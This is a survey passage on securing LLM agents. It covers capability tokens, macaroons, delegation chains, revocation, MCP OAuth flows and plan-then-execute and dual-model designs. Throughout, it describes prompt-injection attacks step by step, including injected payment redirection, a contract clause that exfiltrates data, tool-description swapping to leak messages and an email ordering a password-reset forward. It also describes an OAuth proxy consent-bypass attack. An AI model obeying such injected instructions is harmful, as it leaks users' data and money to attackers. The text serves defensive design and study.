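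The attacks were also not designed to defeat AgentCap. An attacker who knew its payment rule could target the payment amount. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes both benchmarks for using fixed attack templates and for tasks in which the agent's next step rarely depends on what a tool returned. In real tasks it often does, and a check on the source of arguments then refuses more calls. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted AgentDojo to be used for testing attacks adapted to each defense. According to *guardscope* (2026), researchers have published only one such test of a policy-based control. It used a single attack template against a different system, Progent, which withstood it.

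### Are the tokens capabilities?

Suresh and Gao present AgentCap as a capability system and cite Hardy's compiler as the origin of the idea. There is good reason to call it one, because the agent's account gives it no direct access to the bank's server, and the gateway rejects any call without a valid token. Nobody can forge a token, and each one permits a specified action on a specified resource, for a limited time and number of calls.

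One precedent is SPKI, an older access-control standard that uses signed certificates to specify a resource and a kind of access. A program has to choose a certificate and present it with each request. Miller and colleagues count SPKI as a real example of capabilities that work like keys. They rate it safer than access-control lists against confused deputies, but less safe than object capabilities. AgentCap's tokens resemble these certificates, but a token's holder cannot freely hand out copies.

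The case against begins with how the agent gets a token. Under AgentCap, the model writes a tool's name and an account number as text, and the policy engine checks its rules and the agent's identity to decide whether to allow the request. The agent can therefore request a payment to anyone. Hardy's solution needed no file names and no check of authority, and his compiler would have had no way to request the billing file.

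The model proposes a call, and the wrapper obtains the token without the model choosing it. The call then succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues describe the Unix `open()` call in almost the same terms when they explain ambient authority. Viewed as one program, the model and wrapper present a token for everything they do, but the model alone acts by naming objects, subject to a strict check.

The token also leaves out the most important detail of a payment, the recipient. As Suresh and Gao define it, the token names only the resource `bank_account/transfers`, so it would be just as valid for a payment to account 9902. It is tied to account 4471 only because the wrapper forwards the same call that the policy engine approved. This isn't a flaw in their design, because they assume that attackers cannot tamper with the wrapper. But it means that the protection comes from the check and the wrapper,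 while the token is a signed record of a decision already made. If a single program made the decision and forwarded the call, a lone agent would be about as safe without the token.

AgentCap brings back two features of Tymshare's system that Hardy disliked. The first is the declared intent, which works like the "switch hats" call that specified whose authority the compiler was using. The compiler's code could be relied on to specify this correctly, but an injection can influence what the model declares, and Suresh and Gao accept that the declaration proves nothing about the model's purpose. The second is the set of seven conditions, which resemble the fourteen boolean operators in Tymshare's rule for opening a file. In a test policy for customer service, AgentCap's own analysis tool found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because the rule on prerequisites conflicted with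 the rule on forbidden combinations.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) describe CapScope, a similar system they built for coding agents. They more cautiously call it a monitor "rather than an object-capability system" because the model still names files and commands as strings. The same reasoning applies to AgentCap.

CapScope sets the agent's authority before the agent reads any file. A separate model call, given only the user's request and the names of the project's files, proposes which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this proposal into a fixed limit, and each agent working on the task gets only part of it. Text that an agent reads later can't widen the limit. In 75 attacked runs, the injected action took place 3 times, compared with 33 to 47 times under three other arrangements. CapScope completed 68 of the 75 repairs, and the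 others completed between 68 and 72. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still misuse whatever authority the agent reading it already has, because CapScope doesn't check where arguments came from.

AgentCap works as access control when it issues a token and as something like a key system afterwards. Its defense against the confused deputy comes mainly from checking arguments. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the problem for agents that use a web browser, where the agent uses the authority of the user's session to act on a target named by the web page. AgentCap leaves the authority and the target separate and checks whether they belong together, which works only as well as the developer's labels.

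A payment capability in Hardy's sense would name the payee. The user might pick the electricity company from a list on the bank's own screen, and the bank would give the agent a token for one payment of up to $98 to that company. The agent could not follow the attacker's note and pay account 9902, because it would hold no token for that account. But the user would have to choose the payee before the agent started work. If the user asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file, some program would still have to turn the account number in that file into a token, and the same problem of whether to trust the bill would remain.

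## How should authority pass from a user to an agent and on to other agents?

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract. This agent, the orchestrator, reads the contract and passes the formatting to a second agent, the worker. But an attacker has added a clause that tells the reader to send the contract's most sensitive terms to an outside web address before formatting anything.

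The simplest way to equip the worker is to give it the orchestrator's credentials. The worker only has to format text and return it, but it now has ambient authority over everything the orchestrator can reach. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the identity standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare sharing credentials to telling a friend your personal entry code for a night club. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. The report calls this impersonation. With delegation, the giver can withdraw each grant separately, and the records show who used it.

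According to *AI Identity* (2026), ordinary OAuth pushes developers toward having agents impersonate users, because it assumes a single step from one application to one service, with a person present to consent. Without changes to OAuth, an agent ends up reusing the user's token or holding a broad API key.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. A holder can make a restricted copy without contacting the service that issued the original. The method relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short string of bits from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the output without the key or recover the key from the output.

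Suppose a storage service has a secret key K and wants to give the orchestrator access to all its numbered blocks of data. It picks a random number N and computes a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, N)

The macaroon consists of N and s₀. Before passing it on, the orchestrator adds two restrictions, known as caveats. Each time, it uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "blocks 100 to 500")

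s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The worker receives N, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the worker makes a request, the service starts from K, recomputes the chain and checks that the result matches s₂. The service allows the request only if the request meets every caveat. To remove "read only", the worker would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. But the worker can add a third caveat, because s₂ is the key for the next step.

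A macaroon's caveats can limit when a request can be made, its arguments or the network address it comes from. They can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in. In a Python prototype, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took about 96.

Only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires K, and anyone who had K could make a macaroon without restrictions. A macaroon is also a string of bits that works for whoever presents it, and Miller and colleagues conceded that this kind of capability cannot be confined. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) considers such tokens dangerous anywhere in an agent system, because they tend to appear in logs and in the text a model reads. A caveat that ties the macaroon to one device or address reduces the danger.

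Recent work on agents nevertheless uses macaroons. *AIP* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind proposal for delegation between agents builds on them. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses them to let agents pass on narrower authority without contacting a central server at every step.

### A chain of three agents

AgentCap, the system that issues a signed token for each approved tool call, also lets agents delegate. Each token specifies an action *a*, a resource *r*, a budget of *b* calls and an expiry time *e*. A token that an agent can delegate also has a remaining depth *d*, which limits how many more times agents can pass the authority on. Suresh and Gao allow an agent to derive a new token, with values marked ′, only if all five of these conditions hold:

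*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

Suppose a supervisor may read a company's invoices. It delegates to a researcher, which delegates to a checker:

| Token | Action and resource | Calls | Expires at | Remaining depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's | read invoices | 10 | 60 seconds | 2 | issued |
| Researcher's | read invoices | 4 | 40 seconds | 1 | allowed |
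| Checker's, first request | read invoices | 6 | 30 seconds | 0 | refused |
| Checker's, second request | read invoices | 2 | 30 seconds | 0 | allowed |

AgentCap must refuse the first request for the checker because the researcher has only four calls to give, even though the supervisor has ten. The checker can't pass its token on because the next token would need a depth below zero. No token can exceed the one before it, so no token in the chain can exceed the supervisor's.

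When the checker makes a call, the gateway works back along the chain. It checks the signature and limits at each step, confirms that nobody has revoked any token, and finally checks the policy engine's signature on the supervisor's token.

The five conditions compare one new token with one parent, so by themselves they would let the supervisor give ten calls to each of three researchers. Limiting the total to ten also requires a shared count. The conditions also keep the action and resource fixed, so a worker that needs one invoice gets access to all invoices unless the policy engine issued a token for that invoice alone.

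### What DelegateGuard adds

Tran-Truong and colleagues let agents narrow a grant in more ways. In DelegateGuard, each grant specifies:

- the holder, which is the only agent that may use it
- the purpose, such as summarizing a contract
- the labels on the data that the agent may move
- the permitted operations and destinations
- the remaining depth
- whether anyone has revoked it.

A monitor outside the model checks every proposed action against the grant and checks that every earlier grant in the chain is still active. An agent can pass on some or all of its purpose, labels, operations and destinations, but can't add to them. The remaining delegation depth must decrease each time an agent delegates.

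In the contract example, the worker may transform text and send it only to the user. If the worker follows the attacker's clause, the monitor blocks anything sent to the outside address. If the orchestrator follows the clause and tries to add that address to the worker's grant, the monitor rejects the grant.

A system that only tracks labels checks whether a given kind of data may go to a given destination. It would miss a worker that keeps sending data after the user cancels the task, because the data and destination haven't changed. It would also miss an agent that gives a helper more authority than the agent has. DelegateGuard catches both because it records who holds each grant and where the grant came from.

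Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on office tasks such as scheduling and code review. Without controls, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 did, and the agents completed all 45 other runs, which had no attack. All 9 leaks were in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

But in another test, a simple list of approved destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard. Of 26 attacks, 18 leaked data without controls, and three did under either DelegateGuard or the list. DelegateGuard did better in ten additional cases, blocking five attempts to send data after a cancellation and five to send the wrong data to an approved destination, while the list allowed all ten.

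The five refusals for wrong data depend on accurate labels. The design leaves labeling to the software that fetches the data, but in the tests of more adaptive attacks, agents declared their own labels, and an agent that declares none passes the label check. The initial grant of authority matters even more. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to it for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor stopped the other 15 because they relied on revoked authority.

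### What Proposition 1 does and does not guarantee

*DelegateGuard* shows in Proposition 1 that a monitor cannot prevent every leak if it ignores the content and amount of the data an agent sends, yet allows harmless messages to a destination that outsiders can see. The monitor may check the holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination and history of the grant. But a message containing a secret can match a harmless one in all of these details, and the monitor must then allow both.

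This doesn't prove that DelegateGuard prevents every other kind of leak. That claim depends on a separate argument, which assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the labels and starting grant are right. The proposition's wording covers "arbitrary secret content", but its proof keeps the labels the same, so it applies only to a secret that shares a label with permitted data or has lost its own. If a secret reliably kept a label that the grant didn't permit, the monitor could refuse to send it. Labels couldn't help in the code-review task because the agent was supposed to comment on the same vulnerability it had to keep confidential.

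Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend also checking the content of messages sent to destinations that outsiders can see. They tested a simple check that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

### Delegation by identity

Most companies already manage access through an authorization server, which issues tokens to identified users and applications. Two OAuth extensions add support for delegation. Token Exchange lets an agent give the server a token and receive a new one that can record both the user and the agent acting for them. Rich Authorization Requests let an application ask for one action on one resource instead of a broad scope.

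Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a column by a product manager, applies both standards to an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. A token can then permit only viewing that dashboard, and the records distinguish the assistant's call from Emily's. Neither standard settles what Emily is allowed to delegate, so her company has to decide.

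The holder of a macaroon can narrow its authority without contacting a server, but only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, so that server must be reachable at every step of delegation. *AIP* states that OAuth Token Exchange loses the original chain of delegation. Zagidulin and Caballero write that the new token has a field designed to hold the chain, but they know of no deployment that makes such a record available.

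*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues for building on identity by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect (which adds information about the user to OAuth) to cover agents. Its argument is largely practical, because these protocols have been used for years, websites already support them, and a user could set a policy for all their agents in one place. An identity system can also require attenuation, as *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) does by forbidding anyone from delegating more permission than they have.

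### Asking whether a request is authorized

Bucci and colleagues argue that a service should require proof that a request is authorized, rather than proof of who is making it. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, so creating an account for each one is impractical, and punishing it afterwards achieves nothing. They compare an agent's identity to the serial number of a car that has hit yours, which matters less than who is responsible for the car.

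A chain of grants can establish responsibility without a universal register of identities. Suppose Alice delegates a permission to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave, who misuses it. Alice only has to know that the request came through Bob. She holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible.

Zagidulin and Caballero compared existing standards for the same foundation. Only zCaps and UCANs, two formats for signed capabilities, met all five of their criteria for the mechanics of delegation, such as narrowing a grant and passing it on. Identity systems were better at showing which person or company was responsible, and policy languages at expressing detailed rules. The criteria come largely from a list of features that the foundation also uses to argue for capabilities, so the scores are not independent evidence for its position.

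Their claim that these formats are immune to confused deputies "by construction" is too strong for agents, because a stranger's text can still influence which grant a model uses. Bucci and colleagues identify a related problem with grants that cover several resources. The holder of such a grant must specify separately which resource to use, so designating a resource is again separate from having permission to use it. They recommend narrowing the grant to a single resource before using it.

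They also call bans on passing authority an "anti-pattern". An agent that can't delegate can still share its credential or make requests on another agent's behalf, and the records then don't show who wanted the action. This objection also applies to the depth limits in AgentCap and DelegateGuard. The checker in the earlier example can't give its token to another agent, but if the surrounding software lets them communicate, it can read an invoice for that agent and pass on the contents.

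### Taking authority back

In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it. This is simple when one monitor keeps all the records, but harder when agents and services belong to different organizations. Zagidulin and Caballero found that every system they examined needs to contact some server or service to report a revocation or learn about it.

A service that can't get this information must choose between safety and availability. KYA-OS, another capability format, looks up a status list for each link in the chain and treats an unreachable list as a revocation. If a chain depends on three lists that fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time, the agent would be unable to work for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine for one list. A service that checks OAuth tokens locally can continue through an outage, but it also accepts a revoked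 token until the token expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce this danger but require more frequent renewals.

A revocation takes time to spread, even when every server is running. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a three-level chain and found that agents kept carrying out operations while the revocation was still spreading.

Revoking a token also does not stop work that another service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that places a job in a queue before its user cancels the task. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation and revokes the token, and the agent's process stops. A remote worker can still take the job from the queue and carry it out.

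One proposed remedy is for each service to install a barrier against actions that depend on cancelled authority, then account for everything it accepted earlier. In tests, a late action went through in three runs without the barrier and was refused in two runs with it. The tests used no outside services, so they don't show whether real providers would cooperate.

Disabling everything below the cancelled grant can also stop work that should continue, because a worker may be serving another user. *VERA* (2026) avoids this by revoking a single link when an agent has several delegators. Zhu and Wang let such a worker continue only if it switches to authority that doesn't depend on the cancelled grant. If a service can't provide evidence that the old authority has ended, their system reports the result as "indeterminate", however long the user waits.

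## How does the Model Context Protocol authorize access, and how can a proxy server be tricked?

Delegation between organizations requires a shared format for requesting and granting access. For agents, that format is increasingly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI services.

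An application such as Claude Desktop contains an MCP client, which sends the model's tool calls to MCP servers. Each server offers tools, such as one that searches a company's files. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over the web. An authorization server logs the user in and issues the tokens that a remote server accepts. The company that runs the MCP server may also run the authorization server, or leave it to another company.

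The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional and cover only servers reached over the web. A local server, which the application starts on the user's computer, takes its credentials from its environment. Unless someone confines it, it runs with the same privileges as the client, which is an ordinary case of ambient authority.

### From the first request to a token

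Suppose Dana asks an assistant to find a contract on her company's file server, a remote MCP server the assistant has never used.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The file server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself. The reply can also name the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client fetches the document, which names the authorization server, and then fetches the authorization server's description of itself.
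3. The client needs a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorization server. A developer may have arranged one beforehand. Otherwise the client can give the web address of a file that describes it, or register itself on the spot, which is called dynamic client registration.
4. The client generates a random secret and computes a scrambled version of it. It opens Dana's browser at the authorization server and passes along the client ID, the scrambled secret, the scopes and the file server's address. It also gives a redirect address, where the browser should go afterwards.
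5. Dana approves. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with an authorization code, a single-use string that stands for her approval.
6. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and names the file server again. If the secret matches the scrambled version, the authorization server returns an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The file server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this file server.

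The secret in steps 4 and 6 is part of a technique called PKCE. The code passes through the browser, where an attacker may intercept it, but nobody can exchange it for a token without the secret. A client must stop if the authorization server doesn't support PKCE.

PKCE fails if the client sends both the code and the secret to the wrong authorization server. A client deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one may trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The client must therefore remember which authorization server it chose and compare that with the name attached to the code. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers attach their names. If an authorization server has never advertised that it does so, the client accepts a code without a name, and the attack can still work.

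That check is new in the revision of 28 July 2026, the protocol's fifth release according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Delimarsky and Soria Parra were still planning the next release in November 2026 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026). The table combines the history of the first four releases from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) with the latest changes from Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

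| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirements for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 and PKCE for remote servers, with dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | MCP servers name their authorization server and accept only tokens issued for them |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves with a published file, and dynamic registration becomes a fallback |
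| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a code, and dynamic registration is deprecated |

Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will remain until July 2027 or later.

### Why a token should work at only one server

The client names the file server in steps 4 and 6 so that the authorization server can issue a token for that server alone. The server a token is issued for is called the token's audience. Suppose Dana's company uses the same authorization server for a lunch-ordering service that a contractor runs. If her lunch token also worked at the file server, the contractor could use it to read her files, and so could anyone who broke into the contractor's system. The file server prevents this by checking each token's audience and rejecting tokens issued for other servers.

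The client must always name the server it wants to use, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says this binds the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature. Binding limits only where a token works, and the protocol uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A thief who copies Dana's file token from a log can use it at the file server until it expires.

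An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work. The specification forbids the server from simply forwarding the token it received from the client, a practice it calls token passthrough. The server must instead get a separate token from the other service's authorization server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If an outside service accepts tokens meant for the MCP server, a client can send its token directly to that service and bypass any limits the MCP server places on requests. The outside service may also skip checking the token, relying on a check that the MCP server never made. And the service's logs can attribute a request to the wrong party, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

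A separate token solves these problems, but it gives the MCP server its own authority at the outside service. If the server uses that authority for many clients, it can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

### How an attacker tricks a proxy server

A proxy server is an MCP server that connects clients to an outside service. The official guidance describes an attack that is possible when four conditions hold:

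- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside service for all its clients. It may have no choice, because the service may not let clients register themselves.
- The proxy lets clients register themselves with it, and gives each one its own client ID.
- The outside service's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, so that it doesn't have to ask again.
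- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client before it sends the user to the outside service.

Suppose Dana uses such a proxy to give her assistant access to an online document service:

1. Dana connects her assistant through the proxy. The document service asks whether she wants to give the proxy access, and she agrees. The service stores a cookie recording her consent for the proxy's fixed client ID.
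2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a website under the attacker's control as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends Dana a link containing an authorization request for the new client, and she clicks it.
4. Her browser reaches the document service with the proxy's fixed client ID and the cookie from step 1. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
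5. The service sends an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token to Dana's documents.
6. The proxy creates an authorization code of its own and sends it, through Dana's browser, to the new client's redirect address. The attacker now has the code.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to the proxy and uses the proxy to reach Dana's documents.

No language model takes part in this attack. The document service correctly found that Dana had approved the proxy, but she had approved it for use by her own assistant. The service could not identify which client had sent the request because all of the proxy's clients share the same ID at the service.

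The protections in the ordinary flow don't stop this attack either. PKCE ensures that whoever exchanges a code also started the request, and here the attacker did both. The audience check passes because the attacker's token was issued for the proxy.

### Which step each safeguard breaks

The most important safeguard is for the proxy to get Dana's consent separately for each client. It keeps a list of the client IDs she has approved and checks it before sending her browser to the document service. The attacker's client has a new ID, so the proxy has to stop between steps 3 and 4 and ask her. The document service may still skip its own consent prompt because of its cookie, but the cookie is no longer enough to give the client access.

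The proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the access it requests at the outside service, and its redirect address. An attacker can register a client under a familiar name, so the redirect address is often the best clue that something is wrong, though Dana can still approve the request by mistake.

The other required safeguards keep an attacker from getting around this page:

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it prevents |
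|---|---|---|
| The proxy ties any consent cookie of its own to one client ID | Before step 4 | Dana's approval of her assistant also counts for the attacker's client |
| The proxy stores a random value after Dana approves, and requires the same value when her browser returns | Step 5 | A link takes Dana straight to the document service without showing the proxy's page |
| The redirect address must exactly match the registered one | Before step 6 | An attacker uses the ID of a client Dana has approved, but substitutes another address |
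| The page rejects forged submissions and can't appear inside another website | On the consent page | Another website submits the approval for Dana or tricks her into clicking a hidden button |

The proxy should put the random value in Dana's browser only after she approves. Otherwise, she could return from the document service with the right value without having agreed to anything.

Once the proxy records consent for each client, it also needs to match redirect addresses exactly, because an attacker could otherwise use an approved client's ID with a malicious redirect address. Exact matching alone would not stop the original attack, because the attacker properly registered the malicious address.

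Replacing dynamic registration with published files doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker can publish a file on a website too. A proxy that accepts any such file as identification is exposed to much the same risk as one that lets anybody register. The specification's consent rule mentions only dynamically registered clients, but the broader guidance requires proxies to get consent for each client.

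A published file also can't show which program on Dana's computer is requesting access. Desktop applications commonly use a redirect address on the user's own machine, so a malicious program there can present a well-known application's file and collect the code. Dana would see the real application's name on the consent page. The specification recommends an extra warning in such cases.

### What the protocol leaves to developers

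A successful login gives Dana's client a token that lets it use the file server within certain scopes. The specification standardizes how the client gets this token, but each server's developer decides what scopes exist and which tools and arguments they permit. According to the official guidance, a common mistake is to rely on a token's scopes without further checks on the server.

A client can start with narrow scopes and request more when needed, which is called step-up authorization. If Dana's assistant has only `files:read` and tries to save an edited contract, the file server refuses the request and names the missing scope, `files:write`. The client then sends Dana back to the authorization server to approve that scope, gets a new token and tries again. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists this kind of incremental consent among the changes in the November 2025 revision.

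With step-up authorization, an agent that only reads data doesn't hold permission to write it. A developer can make this more precise, because the specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments. For example, a bank's server could require one scope for small payments and another for large ones.

But Dana approves a scope, not a particular call. Suppose a comment hidden in the contract tells the assistant to overwrite the company's price list. If Dana has already approved `files:write` so that the assistant can edit the contract, the file server will also accept the call to overwrite the price list. Even a prompt at the moment of the attack might not help, because she expects the assistant to ask for permission to write.

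Scopes also tend to accumulate. Under the specification, a client asking for a new scope is supposed to request its earlier scopes again, so that it doesn't lose access it needs for other work. The flow has no step for giving up a scope when a task ends, so an agent that does many different jobs under one login can end up with most of the scopes a server offers.

If the server doesn't name the scopes it needs in its first refusal, the client by default requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the basics, but the guidance warns that some developers publish everything. It also recommends that servers ask for related scopes together to reduce the number of prompts, which gives the agent more access than its current call needs. An agent working on its own account may also try to step up its authorization, with no user present to refuse.

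The July 2026 revision makes checks on individual calls easier to add. Each request to a remote server must now include the tool's name in its header, the part that network equipment normally reads. According to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*, the server rejects the request if the header and body don't match. A company can therefore block a tool at a gateway without interpreting the whole message. Servers can also choose arguments to be copied into headers. But someone still has to write the rules, and checking where an argument came from, as AgentCap does, requires information that the headers don't carry.

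The same revision shows how far the protocol is from object capabilities. It removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client a handle for it. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument. An unguessable handle could have served as a capability that both identifies the cart and permits its use, but the guidance forbids this. The server must not treat possession of the handle as proof of identity, and should check that the cart belongs to the user named by the token.

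The rule makes sense because tool arguments pass through the model's text and may end up in logs, where others can copy them. But it separates the cart's name from the permission to use it. A stranger can't use Dana's cart, but if a prompt injection leads her own assistant to name the wrong one of her carts, the request will still pass the check.

An attacker may not need a token. The NSA guide describes a demonstration in which two MCP servers were connected to the same client, one giving access to the user's WhatsApp messages and the other malicious. The malicious server first gave the model a harmless description of its tool. After the second use, it replaced that description with one that manipulated the client into exposing messages from the WhatsApp server. Audience binding would not have prevented this, because the attack used the client's own legitimate access.

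The guide adds that users often don't learn of such changes, because their approval of a server still applies after its behavior changes. It also criticizes the protocol for having no way to exchange permissions based on a user's role when a connection starts. The NSA published the guide in May 2026, before the protocol's latest revision, but that revision's list of changes includes no such exchange. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for companies among the priorities for future releases.

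### How deployed servers handle authorization

To study how MCP servers on the public internet behave, Zhou and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were working MCP servers.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth. OAuth's share is much larger than the 8.5% in the analysis that Ganesan cites, but the earlier figure came from open-source projects and this one from remote servers in operation.

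The 41% overstates how much private data is exposed. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested OAuth logins in detail on a much smaller group. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, which the test method needed. After removing duplicates and servers they could not test, they had 119 left. All 119 had at least one confirmed flaw, with 325 flaws in total. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, and 85.7% had flaws in a category that covers weak or missing PKCE and consent pages that don't show the redirect address.

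These percentages don't describe MCP servers in general. All 119 servers allowed clients to register themselves, so they were bound to be more exposed to registration flaws. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers they couldn't log in to because of strict company access controls, and those may well be better protected.

A confirmed flaw also doesn't guarantee a successful theft. One registration flaw is that a server accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client. An attacker who registers a malicious address still has to get a user to complete the login, and a clear consent page could prevent that. Zhou and colleagues did not take real users' data, for ethical reasons, but their reports to the affected developers led to nine entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

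Of the 119 servers, 81 connected users to an outside service through a second OAuth login, typically under a client ID arranged in advance, and all of them let clients register themselves. These are conditions for the proxy attack, but an attacker could use it to take over an account at one of these 81 only if the outside service remembers the user's consent and the proxy doesn't ask for its own.

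## How do dual-model and plan-then-execute designs keep untrusted text from choosing actions?

The Model Context Protocol's rules determine which servers an agent may use, but the model still chooses the calls after reading whatever those servers return. Developers can filter out text that looks like an attack or train the model to ignore injected instructions, but attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar manipulation, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the defenses.

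Some designers therefore assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the underlying principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. An agent can follow this principle by choosing its actions before it reads anything untrusted, or by leaving the choice to a model that never reads untrusted text.

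### Plan-then-execute

In an ordinary agent, the model picks one call, reads the result and picks the next, so every result can influence what the agent does afterwards. A plan-then-execute agent chooses all its calls at the start. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, divide such an agent into a planner and an executor. The planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, each with the tool it needs, and the executor carries them out. Outside content first reaches the agent during execution, when it can no longer add a call or change the order.

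The executor can be ordinary code, a small model or a complete agent that runs its own loop within each step. An agent inside a step can follow an injected instruction using any tool it has at that moment, which ordinary code can't do. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend giving the executor only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a cost and then email it, the executor has no email tool while it calculates.

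A plan-then-execute design fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance, which is stricter than the defense Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, where the model committed only to a set of tools. Under that defense, an agent that keeps its email tool can send mail at any point in the task, any number of times.

A fixed plan can fail partway through, for example when a website is down. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner write a new plan when this happens, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which results can update the plan throughout the task. But if the planner reads an error message that an attacker wrote, the attacker may influence the new plan, so the protection lasts only until the planner first reads untrusted content. Some tasks can't be fully planned at the start. An agent told to do whatever is on a to-do list, for example,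 has to read the list first.

### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison expects it to have "the potential to go rogue at any moment".

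A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that passes data between the privileged and quarantined models. When a tool returns an email, the controller stores the text under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. If the privileged model calls for a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller inserts the email's text into a request to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`.

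Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. The answer is too restricted to carry an instruction, but an attacker can still make it wrong and so influence which of the privileged model's prepared responses follows.

### Summarizing three emails

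Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to summarize three emails about an office move and send the summary to her colleague Ravi. Two come from coworkers. The third, supposedly from a moving company, contains an instruction to find Nadia's latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar task to illustrate the danger.

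An ordinary agent fetches the emails and adds their text to the model's input alongside Nadia's request. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it calls the search tool, sends the password-reset email to the attacker, and may then finish the summary as usual. The attacker could also have asked it to delete mail or use any of its other tools.

A plan-then-execute agent writes something like this before it opens the mailbox:

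```
emails  = read_emails(topic="office move", count=3)
summary = summarize(emails)
send_email(to="ravi@example.com", body=summary)
```

The plan contains no search for a password-reset email and only one outgoing message, so the instruction can't make the agent forward anything. But the model that writes the summary has read the instruction and may follow it in the text, so Ravi could receive a message from Nadia's account asking him to approve the movers' invoice.

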